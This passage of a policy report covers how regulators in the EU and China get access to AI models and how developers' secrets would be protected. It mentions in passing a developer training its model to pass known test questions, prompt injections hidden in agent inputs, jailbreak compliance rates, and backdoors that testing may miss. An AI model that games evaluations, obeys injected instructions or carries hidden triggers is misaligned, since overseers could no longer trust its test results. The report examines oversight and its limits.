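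None of these agreements governs what the EU may demand from an American or Chinese developer, and the joint statement that the EU and the United States issued in August 2025 has no source-code clause. The United States had also weakened its own position in October 2023, when the Biden administration withdrew its support at the World Trade Organization for proposed rules on source code and data flows because it wanted room to regulate large technology companies at home. The e-commerce text that other members settled on in July 2024 left out source code.

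The Trump administration has gone back to seeking such promises country by country. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to make American companies hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there.

### Are weights source code?

Model weights probably do not count as source code under the USMCA or the EU-UK trade agreement. The USMCA's digital trade chapter does not define source code, but it defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". The EU-UK agreement describes computer programmes as sets of instructions that make computers work. Programmers write source code, whereas training produces weights, which a separate program reads as data.

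A developer could reply that the weights determine what the computer does at every step, so a model can't function without them. This argument is reasonable given the purpose of the bans, but it is hard to reconcile with their wording, because the USMCA protects only algorithms expressed in source code. Lawmakers have also tended to treat source code and weights separately. The Commission's Implementing Regulation lists them as different kinds of access, and the US diffusion rule controlled weights but not ordinary training code.

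On this reading, a treaty could protect a developer's training code but still let governments demand its weights, even though a thief could use the weights much sooner than the code. The Malaysian promise avoids this problem because weights fall easily within "technology" or "proprietary knowledge". Negotiators who want to protect AI models would do better to name weights explicitly and include an exception for regulators.

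### Does the charge fit the EU?

Regulatory review might count as forced technology transfer if the term is defined broadly. A foreign developer must give a European authority access to its technology or risk a fine and perhaps the loss of the European market. The EU also has a motive, since its leaders want to reduce their dependence on American models. The AI Office contains both the inspectors and teams that support European AI research and industry.

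The Commission has also forced a company to share technology with its competitors. In 2004 it ordered Microsoft to give rival makers of server software the information they needed to work with Windows, and an EU court upheld the order in 2007. But the order was a public remedy for abuse of a dominant position, and it covered specifications for connecting products rather than Windows' own code. The rivals who stood to gain included Sun Microsystems, an American company.

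The EU AI Act provides for nothing similar. Inspectors get access so that they can judge compliance and risk, and the same rules apply to France's Mistral. The secrecy duties in Article 78 expressly cover source code, so an official who passed a developer's code to a European company would be breaking the law. The Commission must also take "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures and delete the data once it no longer needs it.

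Article 78 has some gaps. It sets no technical standard for "adequate" security, and inspectors may remember what they saw even after the data is deleted. It also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee enough secrecy, so a third government might see an American developer's test results. Nor does the article prevent disclosures that EU trade-secrets law permits, such as those exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

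The Act protects source code more carefully for high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive fields such as hiring. Under *Article 74*, national authorities may see a system's code only if they need it to assess compliance, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. The Commission's power over general-purpose models does not make code a last resort. It is subject only to the broader requirements that access be appropriate and data strictly necessary. The AI Office would lose little by voluntarily trying tests and documents before requesting code, and doing so would answer part of the American complaint.

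There is no publicly known case of the Commission passing a developer's technology to a European competitor under the AI Act. This is weak reassurance, because the Commission has not yet announced any access decisions. The law itself is a better argument against the charge. The Chinese system, as USTR described it, gave officials wide discretion and companies little recourse, while a developer can challenge the Commission in court, at least if it does so before inspectors begin their examination.

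### Experts and their next jobs

The outside experts the European Commission may appoint are a more realistic worry than a deliberate transfer. The Commission's Implementing Regulation binds them to the EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy, which continues after their work ends. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must also assess whether they have, or can use, proper information security procedures.

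These duties forbid an expert to give a new employer a document or describe a secret method, but they can do little about an expert who avoids an approach that failed elsewhere. A developer would also find it very hard to prove where the idea came from.

The regulation does not restrict where experts can work after examining a model for the Commission. Even those who have spent weeks studying its internal states have no duty to report a new job, although the Commission could write one into their contracts. The rules are stricter for the outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's file on behalf of an accused company. If one of them joins that company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both the person and the accused company must tell the Commission. The person must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the restricted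 documents.

Uuk proposed the 12-month ban mainly to stop experts from writing favourable assessments to secure a job. It would also reduce leaks, because much of what an expert remembered would be out of date after a year. But it would make recruitment harder for the AI Office, since few qualified people would accept a short contract that kept them out of the industry for a year. A ban limited to experts who have read training code or internal documents might be a sensible compromise.

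### Switching off the logs

Uuk supported the Commission's power to make a developer turn off logging during an evaluation, because a developer that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. If inspectors asked 500 questions about nerve agents, for example, the developer could train the model to refuse those questions and little else.

But the developer's logs also help detect theft. They can show that someone is using an inspector's account at three in the morning from an unfamiliar country, or that far more data is leaving the system than the test should need. With the logs off, an intruder with a stolen login could work unobserved. If secrets about the model later appeared elsewhere, the Commission might also be unable to prove that its own staff had not leaked them.

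The regulation allows the Commission to disable logs only "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, which leaves room for compromise. The developer could record login times, locations and data volumes without recording the questions and answers. The Commission, or a third party that both sides trust, could hold the full log and open it only after a suspected theft. The regulation requires neither arrangement. Missing logs would matter little for ordinary API tests, but a demand to switch off all logging while inspectors work directly with the weights would be hard to defend.

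### Would the weights be safe in Brussels?

Hackers have stolen companies' secrets from an EU regulator before. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which the companies had submitted for approval. Some of the stolen material appeared online the following month, and the agency said the hackers had altered some correspondence before publishing it. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI developers, because the companies had to give the regulator those documents in order to sell their product, and the hackers stole them from the regulator's systems.

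Other attacks reached less comparable material. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that hackers had been reading the EU's diplomatic cables for about three years. In January 2026 an attack on the system that manages the Commission's mobile phones may have exposed staff names and numbers, and in March attackers took data from the cloud infrastructure behind its public websites. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the EU institutions were not adequately prepared for the threats they faced. It counted more than ten times as many significant incidents in 2021 as in 2018.

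The Commission could protect a set of weights much better than it protects a website. Developers are also vulnerable to theft. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. But keeping a copy in Brussels as well as California would give thieves a second target, and the weights would be only as safe as they were at the less secure site.

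Published security standards also favor tight control of model weights. RAND's 2024 study of model weights defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It recommends keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. RAND judged that companies could not yet meet the highest level and would need help from national security agencies to do so. The EU's own Code of Practice expects signatories to encrypt their weights and keep a register of every device and location that holds them.

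The Commission does not appear to have published a comparable standard for the weights it holds. In May its spokesman promised only that it would take the necessary precautions, The Decoder reported. A developer could sue the EU for damages after a theft, but it would have to prove a serious breach of the law, and damages would not undo the theft.

### Which access carries a serious risk

The table rates the danger to the developer if the regulator acts in good faith but is fallible.

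| Access | Most likely leak | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public version through an API | Bulk copying of answers | Low |
| Version without safeguards through an API | Stolen login, used for attacks | Moderate |
| Internal states, on the developer's servers | Stolen login, partial reconstruction of the model | Moderate, lower with limits on outgoing data |
| Training code, data records and internal documents | Know-how that reaches a competitor | Serious if outside experts take part |
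| Weights, on the developer's servers | Stolen login, copying through a badly built interface | Moderate to serious |
| A copy of the weights | Theft from the regulator | Severe |

If a government wanted to help its own companies, code and documents would be at serious risk even if no outside experts were involved. Secrecy rules would offer little protection, because the people meant to enforce them would be passing on the material.

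Developers have a strong case against sending any regulator a copy of the weights, especially because inspectors can run nearly all the same tests on the company's own machines. They have a reasonable case for showing training code only in a secure room, and only to permanent officials rather than outside experts. Fear of theft is a poor reason to refuse API access, even to a version of the model without safeguards, because the company can issue a login for a few weeks, restrict it to known computers and cancel it as soon as something looks wrong.

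## How does China examine foreign models?

China reviews public AI services before they launch, but its published rules require much less access than the EU can demand. A company tests its own model against a national standard and reports the results to the CAC, China's internet regulator, whose officials then prompt the model themselves. The rules for this review don't require the company to hand over weights or source code. Still, almost no foreign models are on the Chinese market, partly because the standard requires models to respect Chinese political limits and partly because the leading American developers forbid the use of their models from China.

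### Who has to file

In July 2023, the CAC and six other agencies issued the basic rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (available in English from AGORA). The rules cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Research is exempt, and so are tools that a company uses only internally. An American developer would therefore probably not need the CAC's review to supply a restricted hacking model to a few Chinese banks for their own use.

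Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress translation, 2023) to apply for a security assessment and file their algorithms. A chatbot that anyone can use almost certainly qualifies, since it can influence what people think. An earlier draft would have required the assessment for every public generative AI service.

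China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms introduced algorithm filing. A company submits the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment and a description for publication. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the rules on synthetic media also require companies supplying the underlying technology to file. An American developer that sold API access to a Chinese chatbot company could therefore have to file too.

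The security assessment has become a separate filing for generative AI services. A company applies through its local CAC office, and the national CAC publishes the names of services that complete the procedure.

### The tests in the national standard

Since 1 November 2025, these applications have been judged mainly against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. That document, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, required companies to assess themselves and submit the report when they filed.

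The "T" in the new standard's number means it is recommended rather than mandatory. But one of its stated purposes is to support the filing procedure, so a company that ignored it would probably fail to complete its filing. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which range from subversion and harm to the national image to terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest concern business misconduct, the rights of individuals, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company has to pass these checks:

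| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People read the training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Software scans the training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| People judge the model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Software judges the model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
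| Sensitive questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model can thus pass the manual test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which is more lenient than Chinese censorship's reputation might suggest. The company draws the questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it must update every month. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each core-values and discrimination risk, but only 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them on core values and discrimination.

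To pass, a foreign developer would have to train the model itself to give acceptable answers. The model could not refuse to discuss China, because the questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A filter on the outputs would not be enough either, because the standard applies the 90% mark to model-generated content, which it defines as what the model produces directly, before any other processing.

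The rules on training data may be even harder to meet. A company must sample each source before collecting data from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" by Chinese standards. Assessors then check at least a tenth of the sampling records. A developer that trained its model for American and European users would have no such records, and could not produce them afterward because the sampling has to happen before collection. It might be easier for the developer to train a new model for China.

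Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list of drafting organisations includes no foreign AI developer, so foreign developers had little say in what the test measures. Helping to draft the standard does not, however, let a company read its competitors' applications.

### What the applicant hands over

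The written rules specify only part of what a company has to provide. Chinese lawyers and filing consultants describe the rest in their guides for applicants.

| What the company provides | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|
| A report on its own security assessment | TC260-003 |
| The algorithm's type, a self-assessment and a public description | Rules on algorithm filing |
| An explanation of the training data's sources, size and types, the annotation rules and how the algorithm works | Article 19 of the Interim Measures, during an inspection |
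| The user agreement, annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions | Practitioners' guides |
| A test account or API access | Practitioners' guides |
| Weights or source code | Neither the written rules nor the usual guides |

Annotation rules are the instructions for the people who label training examples or grade a model's answers. They can be commercially valuable because they show how a company shapes its model's behaviour.

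The standard requires companies to audit their code for security flaws and to check their models for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). But the assessor reviews the records of those audits and has no instruction to read the code.

The broadest power is in Article 19, which requires companies to give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support. An official could argue that this includes source code or even weights. The same article requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential. The CAC is not publicly known to have used Article 19 to obtain a foreign developer's weights, but American companies in other industries have complained that Chinese officials made such demands orally, and an oral demand might never become public.

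In July 2024, the *Financial Times* published one of the fullest accounts of how the review works in practice. It reported that officials put large numbers of questions to models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, many on politically sensitive subjects, and also reviewed training data. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a team had carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, and the process took months. These were all Chinese companies, so the account is only weak evidence of how the CAC would treat an American one.

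### The barriers to a foreign developer

Article 20 of the Interim Measures covers developers that try to serve Chinese users from abroad without filing. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. China already has the network controls to do this, whereas the EU would have to fine an uncooperative foreign company and then collect the money.

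A developer that wants to file probably needs a Chinese subsidiary, because applications go through a local CAC office. The Interim Measures also require foreign investors to follow China's investment rules. Those rules bar foreign investors from online news and publishing and cap foreign ownership of many other online services at 50%, although China has relaxed the cap in some pilot areas since 2024. A chatbot that writes articles and answers questions about current events could be subject to several of these limits.

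Foreign companies have a much easier route if they use a Chinese model. A product that calls an already filed model through an API needs only to register with the local CAC office and display the model's name and filing number. A German carmaker could therefore build Alibaba's Qwen into its cars without submitting a model of its own. A Chinese app that calls GPT or Claude cannot use this route, because nobody appears to have filed either model. Under TC260-003, companies that built on someone else's model were supposed to use a filed one. The final standard's rules on models omit this instruction, but the registration procedure has much the same effect.

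By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 products had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals ten months earlier at 748 and 435.

At least two of the filed services belong to foreign companies, Apple and Samsung, but they may not both run on foreign models. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly digest, reported in July that several Samsung flagship phones would carry MiniCPM, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest. Apple is the only foreign company known to have trained its own model for a service on the list.

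### Apple's long wait

Apple unveiled Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in June 2024. Outside China, Apple combines its own models with ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT is unavailable in China, Apple looked for a Chinese partner. It considered ByteDance and Baidu before choosing Alibaba, according to AppleInsider's *Alibaba announces upgraded Qwen3 AI model compatible with Apple platforms*. Alibaba's chairman confirmed the partnership in February 2025.

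The deal then met resistance from both governments. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the White House and members of Congress were scrutinising it, and the *Financial Times* reported a few weeks later that the application had stalled at the CAC amid the trade dispute. The features once appeared on some iPhones in mainland China without approval, but Apple said this was not an official launch. City News Service's *Apple says Chinese mainland iPhone AI rollout not official* cites a Bloomberg editor who suspected the release was accidental, partly because the system seemed to use Google's image search, which China blocks.

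The CAC cleared Apple's service on 15 July 2026, along with services from Samsung and five Chinese phone makers. These were the first smartphone AI models it had approved, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple filed through its own subsidiary in Shanghai. Because the service it filed runs on the phone itself, the limits on foreign-owned online services may have been less of a problem.

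Apple has trained a large language model specifically for China rather than relying on Qwen alone, according to three people cited in *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard in August. This would make Apple the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer a proprietary model there. Reuters could not establish how tasks would be divided between Apple's model and the Chinese ones.

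Apple also has to control the model's output on people's phones. For models that run on a device, the standard requires a security module that checks outputs against a keyword list, updates the list regularly and keeps safety logs. Code in a test version of Apple's software matches this fairly closely. TechNode reported that a local company would provide a "required security mechanism", which the phone would download and update automatically. The code also indicates that users' requests would stay on the phone and not go to Apple or the local company. That could still satisfy the standard, because a company can either upload the logs or make them exportable from the device.

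Apple needed further permission after the July filing. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) relays a report that the industry ministry later granted permits to add two Alibaba models to iPhones. On 31 October Apple announced that testing would begin on 4 November and the public release would follow in December. Users will be able to send questions, documents and photos to Qwen if they give permission each time, and Alibaba says it will not train its models on this material. The release leaves out the more advanced version of Siri that Apple unveiled in June, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026).

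In November, Apple extended its filing to iPads and laptops, as ifeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) reported. As of 2 December, Apple Intelligence had not yet been publicly released in China, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

Training a separate model probably allowed Apple to keep the models it uses elsewhere out of the CAC's review. In exchange, Apple accepted a delay of more than two years and a weaker product. Alibaba supported the training of Apple's model, so its engineers may have learned more about Apple's methods than any official who read the application. The two companies have not published the terms of that work.

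### American developers' own bans

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer GPT or Claude in China, even if the CAC were willing to approve them. OpenAI does not list China as a supported country, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and banned companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China. A Chinese group therefore cannot buy access to Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore.

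Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use its models to help train competing ones. The first concern also applies to the CAC's review. Anthropic will not sell ordinary API access to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, so it is unlikely to give a Chinese state agency a test account and a description of its training data.

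The companies set these bans themselves and could lift them without asking Congress. They also vary between companies. When OpenAI tightened its blocking in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service, from data centres outside the country. The Interim Measures do not prevent this, because they do not cover tools that a business uses only internally. But the US order of June 2026 cited the risk that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence, and a developer that opened an office in Beijing to seek the CAC's approval would invite the same accusation.

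### A different purpose from the EU's

The CAC mainly wants to know what a service will say to the Chinese public, while the AI Office is supposed to find out whether a model could cause a disaster. The standard's 31 risks don't include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a model escaping its operators' control. The closest is "promotion of terrorism", but a model can explain how to culture a pathogen without promoting terrorism.

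This difference explains much of the gap in access. Officials can judge whether a model gives acceptable answers about Chinese history by asking it questions. The AI Office's questions are harder to answer from outputs alone, so it has a better reason to ask for internal states. But the Chinese system is more specific in some respects. It sets numerical pass marks and minimum sample sizes for training data, whereas the EU leaves providers to justify most of their own thresholds. The CAC also has far more experience reviewing services than the AI Office.

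China's rules may be moving closer to the EU's concerns. An amended Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 gives AI governance a firmer legal basis, according to the January issue of Merits & Tree's digest. Most of the year's other changes still covered the public's use of AI. Rules on services that imitate human companions took effect in July, and the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. The same month, the national planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law. In November it repeated the promise and said China would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

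A government-backed framework from September 2025 already covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons, but it is not binding. If the new standards make tests for these risks compulsory, asking a model questions may no longer be enough for the CAC. It could then demand that an American developer provide a version of its model without safeguards or access to the model's internal states. The US government would be much less likely to allow this for China than for the EU.

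## Could a European regulator inspect a Chinese model?

A European regulator can test many of the best Chinese models without asking anyone, because their developers publish the weights. Inspecting a closed Chinese model, or learning how a company trained and tested an open one, would be much harder. The evidence the regulator would need is mostly in China, and several Chinese laws could stop the company from sending it.

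### What open weights give a regulator

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The AI Office could keep its copy even if Moonshot later withdrew the model. The Office would not need an access decision, so Moonshot would have none to challenge in court. To request risk-reduction measures, however, the Office would have to run its tests as a formal Article 92 evaluation.

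Hardware is a manageable obstacle to inspecting a Chinese model. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up more than 2 terabytes, so an inspector would need at least 25 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load them, and more to run long tests. The EU's public supercomputers have thousands of comparable chips.

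A download does not normally include earlier versions of the model, and without those or the training data, inspectors may be unable to check a developer's claims. If a developer says it removed hacking material from its training data, inspectors can confirm that the model is bad at hacking, but they cannot tell whether the developer filtered the data or used safety training afterwards to hide the skill. The difference matters because a criminal could probably undo safety training more easily than filtering. A version from before the safety training would help inspectors tell which the developer did.

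### Tests without the developer's help

The US testing body CAISI has the most experience with this kind of inspection. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with several American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

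CAISI evaluated later models soon after their release. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month it came out, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Twenty-two days later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it equal to OpenAI's six-month-older GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking ability. The results on safeguards and security were mixed. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading American models on the agency's combined measure, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

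In July CAISI and AISI tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One test, ExploitBench, divides the development of an attack into milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that neither model produced a full exploit, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks.

The two agencies also gave Kimi K3 a foothold in a simulated company network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The test shows that the model can carry out such an attack on a network with no active defenders, but one success in ten is compatible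 with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

A regulator could repeat all these tests, but it would get answers to only some of its questions. No test of the finished model can establish whether the developer met its duties to report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The company's own chatbot may also use different filters or a different version of the model. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on other models' answers, may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on exploits. Moonshot's training records could confirm or rule this out far better than further tests.

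Hidden backdoors are harder to rule out, because a model might respond to a trigger that nobody thought to try. Testers can sometimes find a backdoor, and having the weights helps, but a clean result is fairly weak evidence that the model has none. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* is therefore too optimistic when it lists the presence of backdoors among the things testers can measure, along with vulnerability to jailbreaks and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary.

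### Which Chinese laws could block an answer?

Alibaba has not published the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max, so without the company's help the AI Office would have only the access a paying customer has. It would also need Moonshot's help to see the internal records on Kimi. The Nuctech ruling suggests that EU courts would not accept Chinese law as an excuse for refusing. But either company would still have to weigh the penalties it could face in China for complying, which depend on which laws apply.

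Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is the most direct obstacle. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in the country to foreign "judicial or law enforcement" bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. The law does not define a law enforcement body, but the term probably covers the AI Office when it makes a formal request. The Office can compel answers, the Commission can fine companies that withhold them, and the Chinese term commonly includes administrative regulators. It is less clear whether Article 36 applies to a voluntary conversation about safety.

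The maximum fine for a company is 5 million yuan (roughly EUR 600,000), far less than the EUR 15 million or more that the Commission could impose. But the Chinese authorities can also suspend the company's business or revoke its licence, which would be much worse for a company that earns most of its money in China.

Article 36 applies only to data stored in China. If Alibaba ran Qwen4-Max for European customers from a data centre in Germany, the article would not cover that copy of the weights, and the Commission could inspect it there without China's consent. Training records would normally still be in China, and moving them to Europe could require approval under China's separate rules on data exports.

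State secrets law covers less material but carries heavier penalties, including prison. Its categories include science and technology, but a commercial model's ordinary test results are probably not state secrets. Records of work for the military, data supplied by a ministry, or weapons tests run with a government laboratory could well be. The state's secrecy authorities decide unclear cases, so a cautious company might ask them before sending anything sensitive to Brussels. The Commission's deadline could pass while the company waited for an answer.

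### The export catalogue

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. CSET translated the version revised in July 2025. The catalogue has included a few AI technologies since 2020, among them personalised recommendation methods, whose listing gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok's American business.

A draft published on 16 October 2026 would add 23 more. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the government had been discussing limits on foreign access for months and had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about them. Chan reports that companies would need a licence to export models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national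 data. Xinhua reports that the ban would also cover techniques for generating malicious code with AI, while AI methods for finding software flaws would need a licence.

The draft is narrower than the summer's talks might have suggested. A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the controls would not cover API access, apps or small versions that run on a user's device. They would cover installing a restricted model abroad, but a company could get an automatic licence to do so on its own overseas cloud or to publish its weights. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the AI Office could keep using any weights it had downloaded.

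Giving material to a regulator may not count as an export. Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and answering a compulsory request is none of these in any ordinary sense. But the spokesperson described the main test as whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. By that test, sending Qwen4-Max's weights to Brussels would need a licence if the model met the draft's criteria. A summary of safety tests would probably not need one, unless it explained how to build the restricted technology.

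A notice from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) has required companies to register certain exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. It covers foreign takeovers, as well as sales and licences to foreign users. It does not mention regulators, but the ministry can add other cases. Companies do not need the ministry's permission to register, but they must tell it who will receive the technology and for what purpose.

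The table assumes that the draft takes effect unchanged and that the company keeps its records in China.

| What the AI Office wants | Data Security Law | State secrets law | Draft export catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights already published | Does not apply | Very unlikely to apply | Exempt |
| API access to a closed model | Probably does not apply | Very unlikely to apply | Exempt |
| A copy of a closed model's weights | Approval needed | Applies only if the model contains secrets | Licence probably needed for the largest models |
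| Training data and internal test records | Approval needed | May apply to government data or joint tests | Applies if they reveal listed technology |

### Blocking orders and people

China can also forbid a company to answer a request it has already received. In May, the Ministry of Justice used Decree 835, a regulation of April 2026, to block the Commission's requests to Nuctech. It did the same in August for requests in an EU subsidy investigation of the online retailer JD.com, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*. In the August announcement, the ministry objected to "extensive and unnecessary" requests for information about activities in China, without specifying which ones, but did not dispute the EU's right to investigate JD.com.

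Neither case concerned the AI Act. The ministry has to consider whether the conduct under investigation has a sufficient connection with the foreign state, and selling a model in Europe clearly has one. A narrow request about that model would be harder to condemn than the broad requests in the subsidy cases. But the ministry also has to consider China's security and development interests, so it could block almost any request for a leading model's training records. Companies can apply for an exception, though CMS found no public example of one.

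Decree 835 could also affect the outside experts the Commission appoints. China can put foreigners who help carry out a blocked measure on a "Malicious Entity List", then refuse them visas, freeze their assets in China or ban Chinese companies from dealing with them. The government had not publicly used the list when CMS wrote. Even so, a European testing firm with Chinese clients might decline to work on a Chinese model.

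Interviewing a developer's staff could also be difficult. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The authorities could issue a similar warning about Brussels without publishing a rule.

### How Chinese developers stand under the AI Act

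The AI Act's heaviest duties may not apply to every well-known Chinese model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The duties would apply to V3 only if the Commission designated it as a systemic-risk model, and tests on the downloaded weights could help to justify that designation.

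Chinese companies that already sell in Europe should be familiar with the duty to appoint an authorised representative, because EU data protection and product safety laws impose similar ones (Friedl, 2025). It is not publicly known which Chinese model developers have appointed a representative under the AI Act.

No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in August 2025. According to Zhang Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese site Huxiu, Chinese developers were also missing a year later from the roughly 190 signatories of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, and Lenovo was the only Chinese company named as a signatory. Zhang suggests that developers fear a larger presence in Europe could prompt Beijing to restrict the export of their weights. That is possible, but a company might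 also decline to sign because a voluntary code brings extra work.

Chinese developers may have been among the Asian companies that received the AI Office's August requests for information, but the Commission has not named any.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

The best-documented European attempt to question a Chinese model developer came from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, how they had used it in training and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer.

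The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante called the answer "completely insufficient", ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation. The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026).

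The study describes DeepSeek's behaviour in Europe as reluctant and reactive, but says the company eventually took meaningful steps to comply. It attributes the difference from other regions to regulators' unequal leverage, their means of holding the company to account, and the value of each market. In South Korea, where the privacy regulator had downloads suspended in February 2025, the company cooperated and the app returned in April. The study also acknowledges that DeepSeek may just have been a small company facing many regulators at once.

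DeepSeek was more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, whose request was easier to meet. The authority closed its own case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false information. Such warnings cost little and reveal nothing about how the company trains its models.

The AI Office would start from a better legal position than the Garante did, because a developer that had uploaded its weights to a public repository could hardly argue that it was not on the EU market. *DeepSeek One Year Later* describes data protection law's requirement to appoint a representative as an important means of enforcement. The AI Act's similar requirement could be equally useful, but a representative in the EU cannot produce training records that the parent company keeps in Hangzhou.

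The Italian ban put pressure on DeepSeek's service but did not give the public an account of how the company had trained its models. Italians could also still download the published weights and run them on their own computers.

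## Can European regulators rely on American and British evaluations?

European regulators can use foreign test results as evidence, and AISI's are often better than anything the AI Office could currently produce itself. But under the AI Act, these results cannot replace the Commission's own evaluation when the Commission wants a company to reduce a systemic risk. The supply of results could also be interrupted, because AISI tests unreleased models only with their developers' consent. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked two American developers to temporarily withhold new models from AISI.

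### What reliance would mean in law

Some regulators formally accept each other's inspections, as medicines authorities do with drug factories. Similarly, Article 39 of the AI Act lets European authorities authorise a testing body in another country to certify high-risk AI systems, if that country has an agreement with the EU. The Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, so a good result from AISI would not bind the AI Office.

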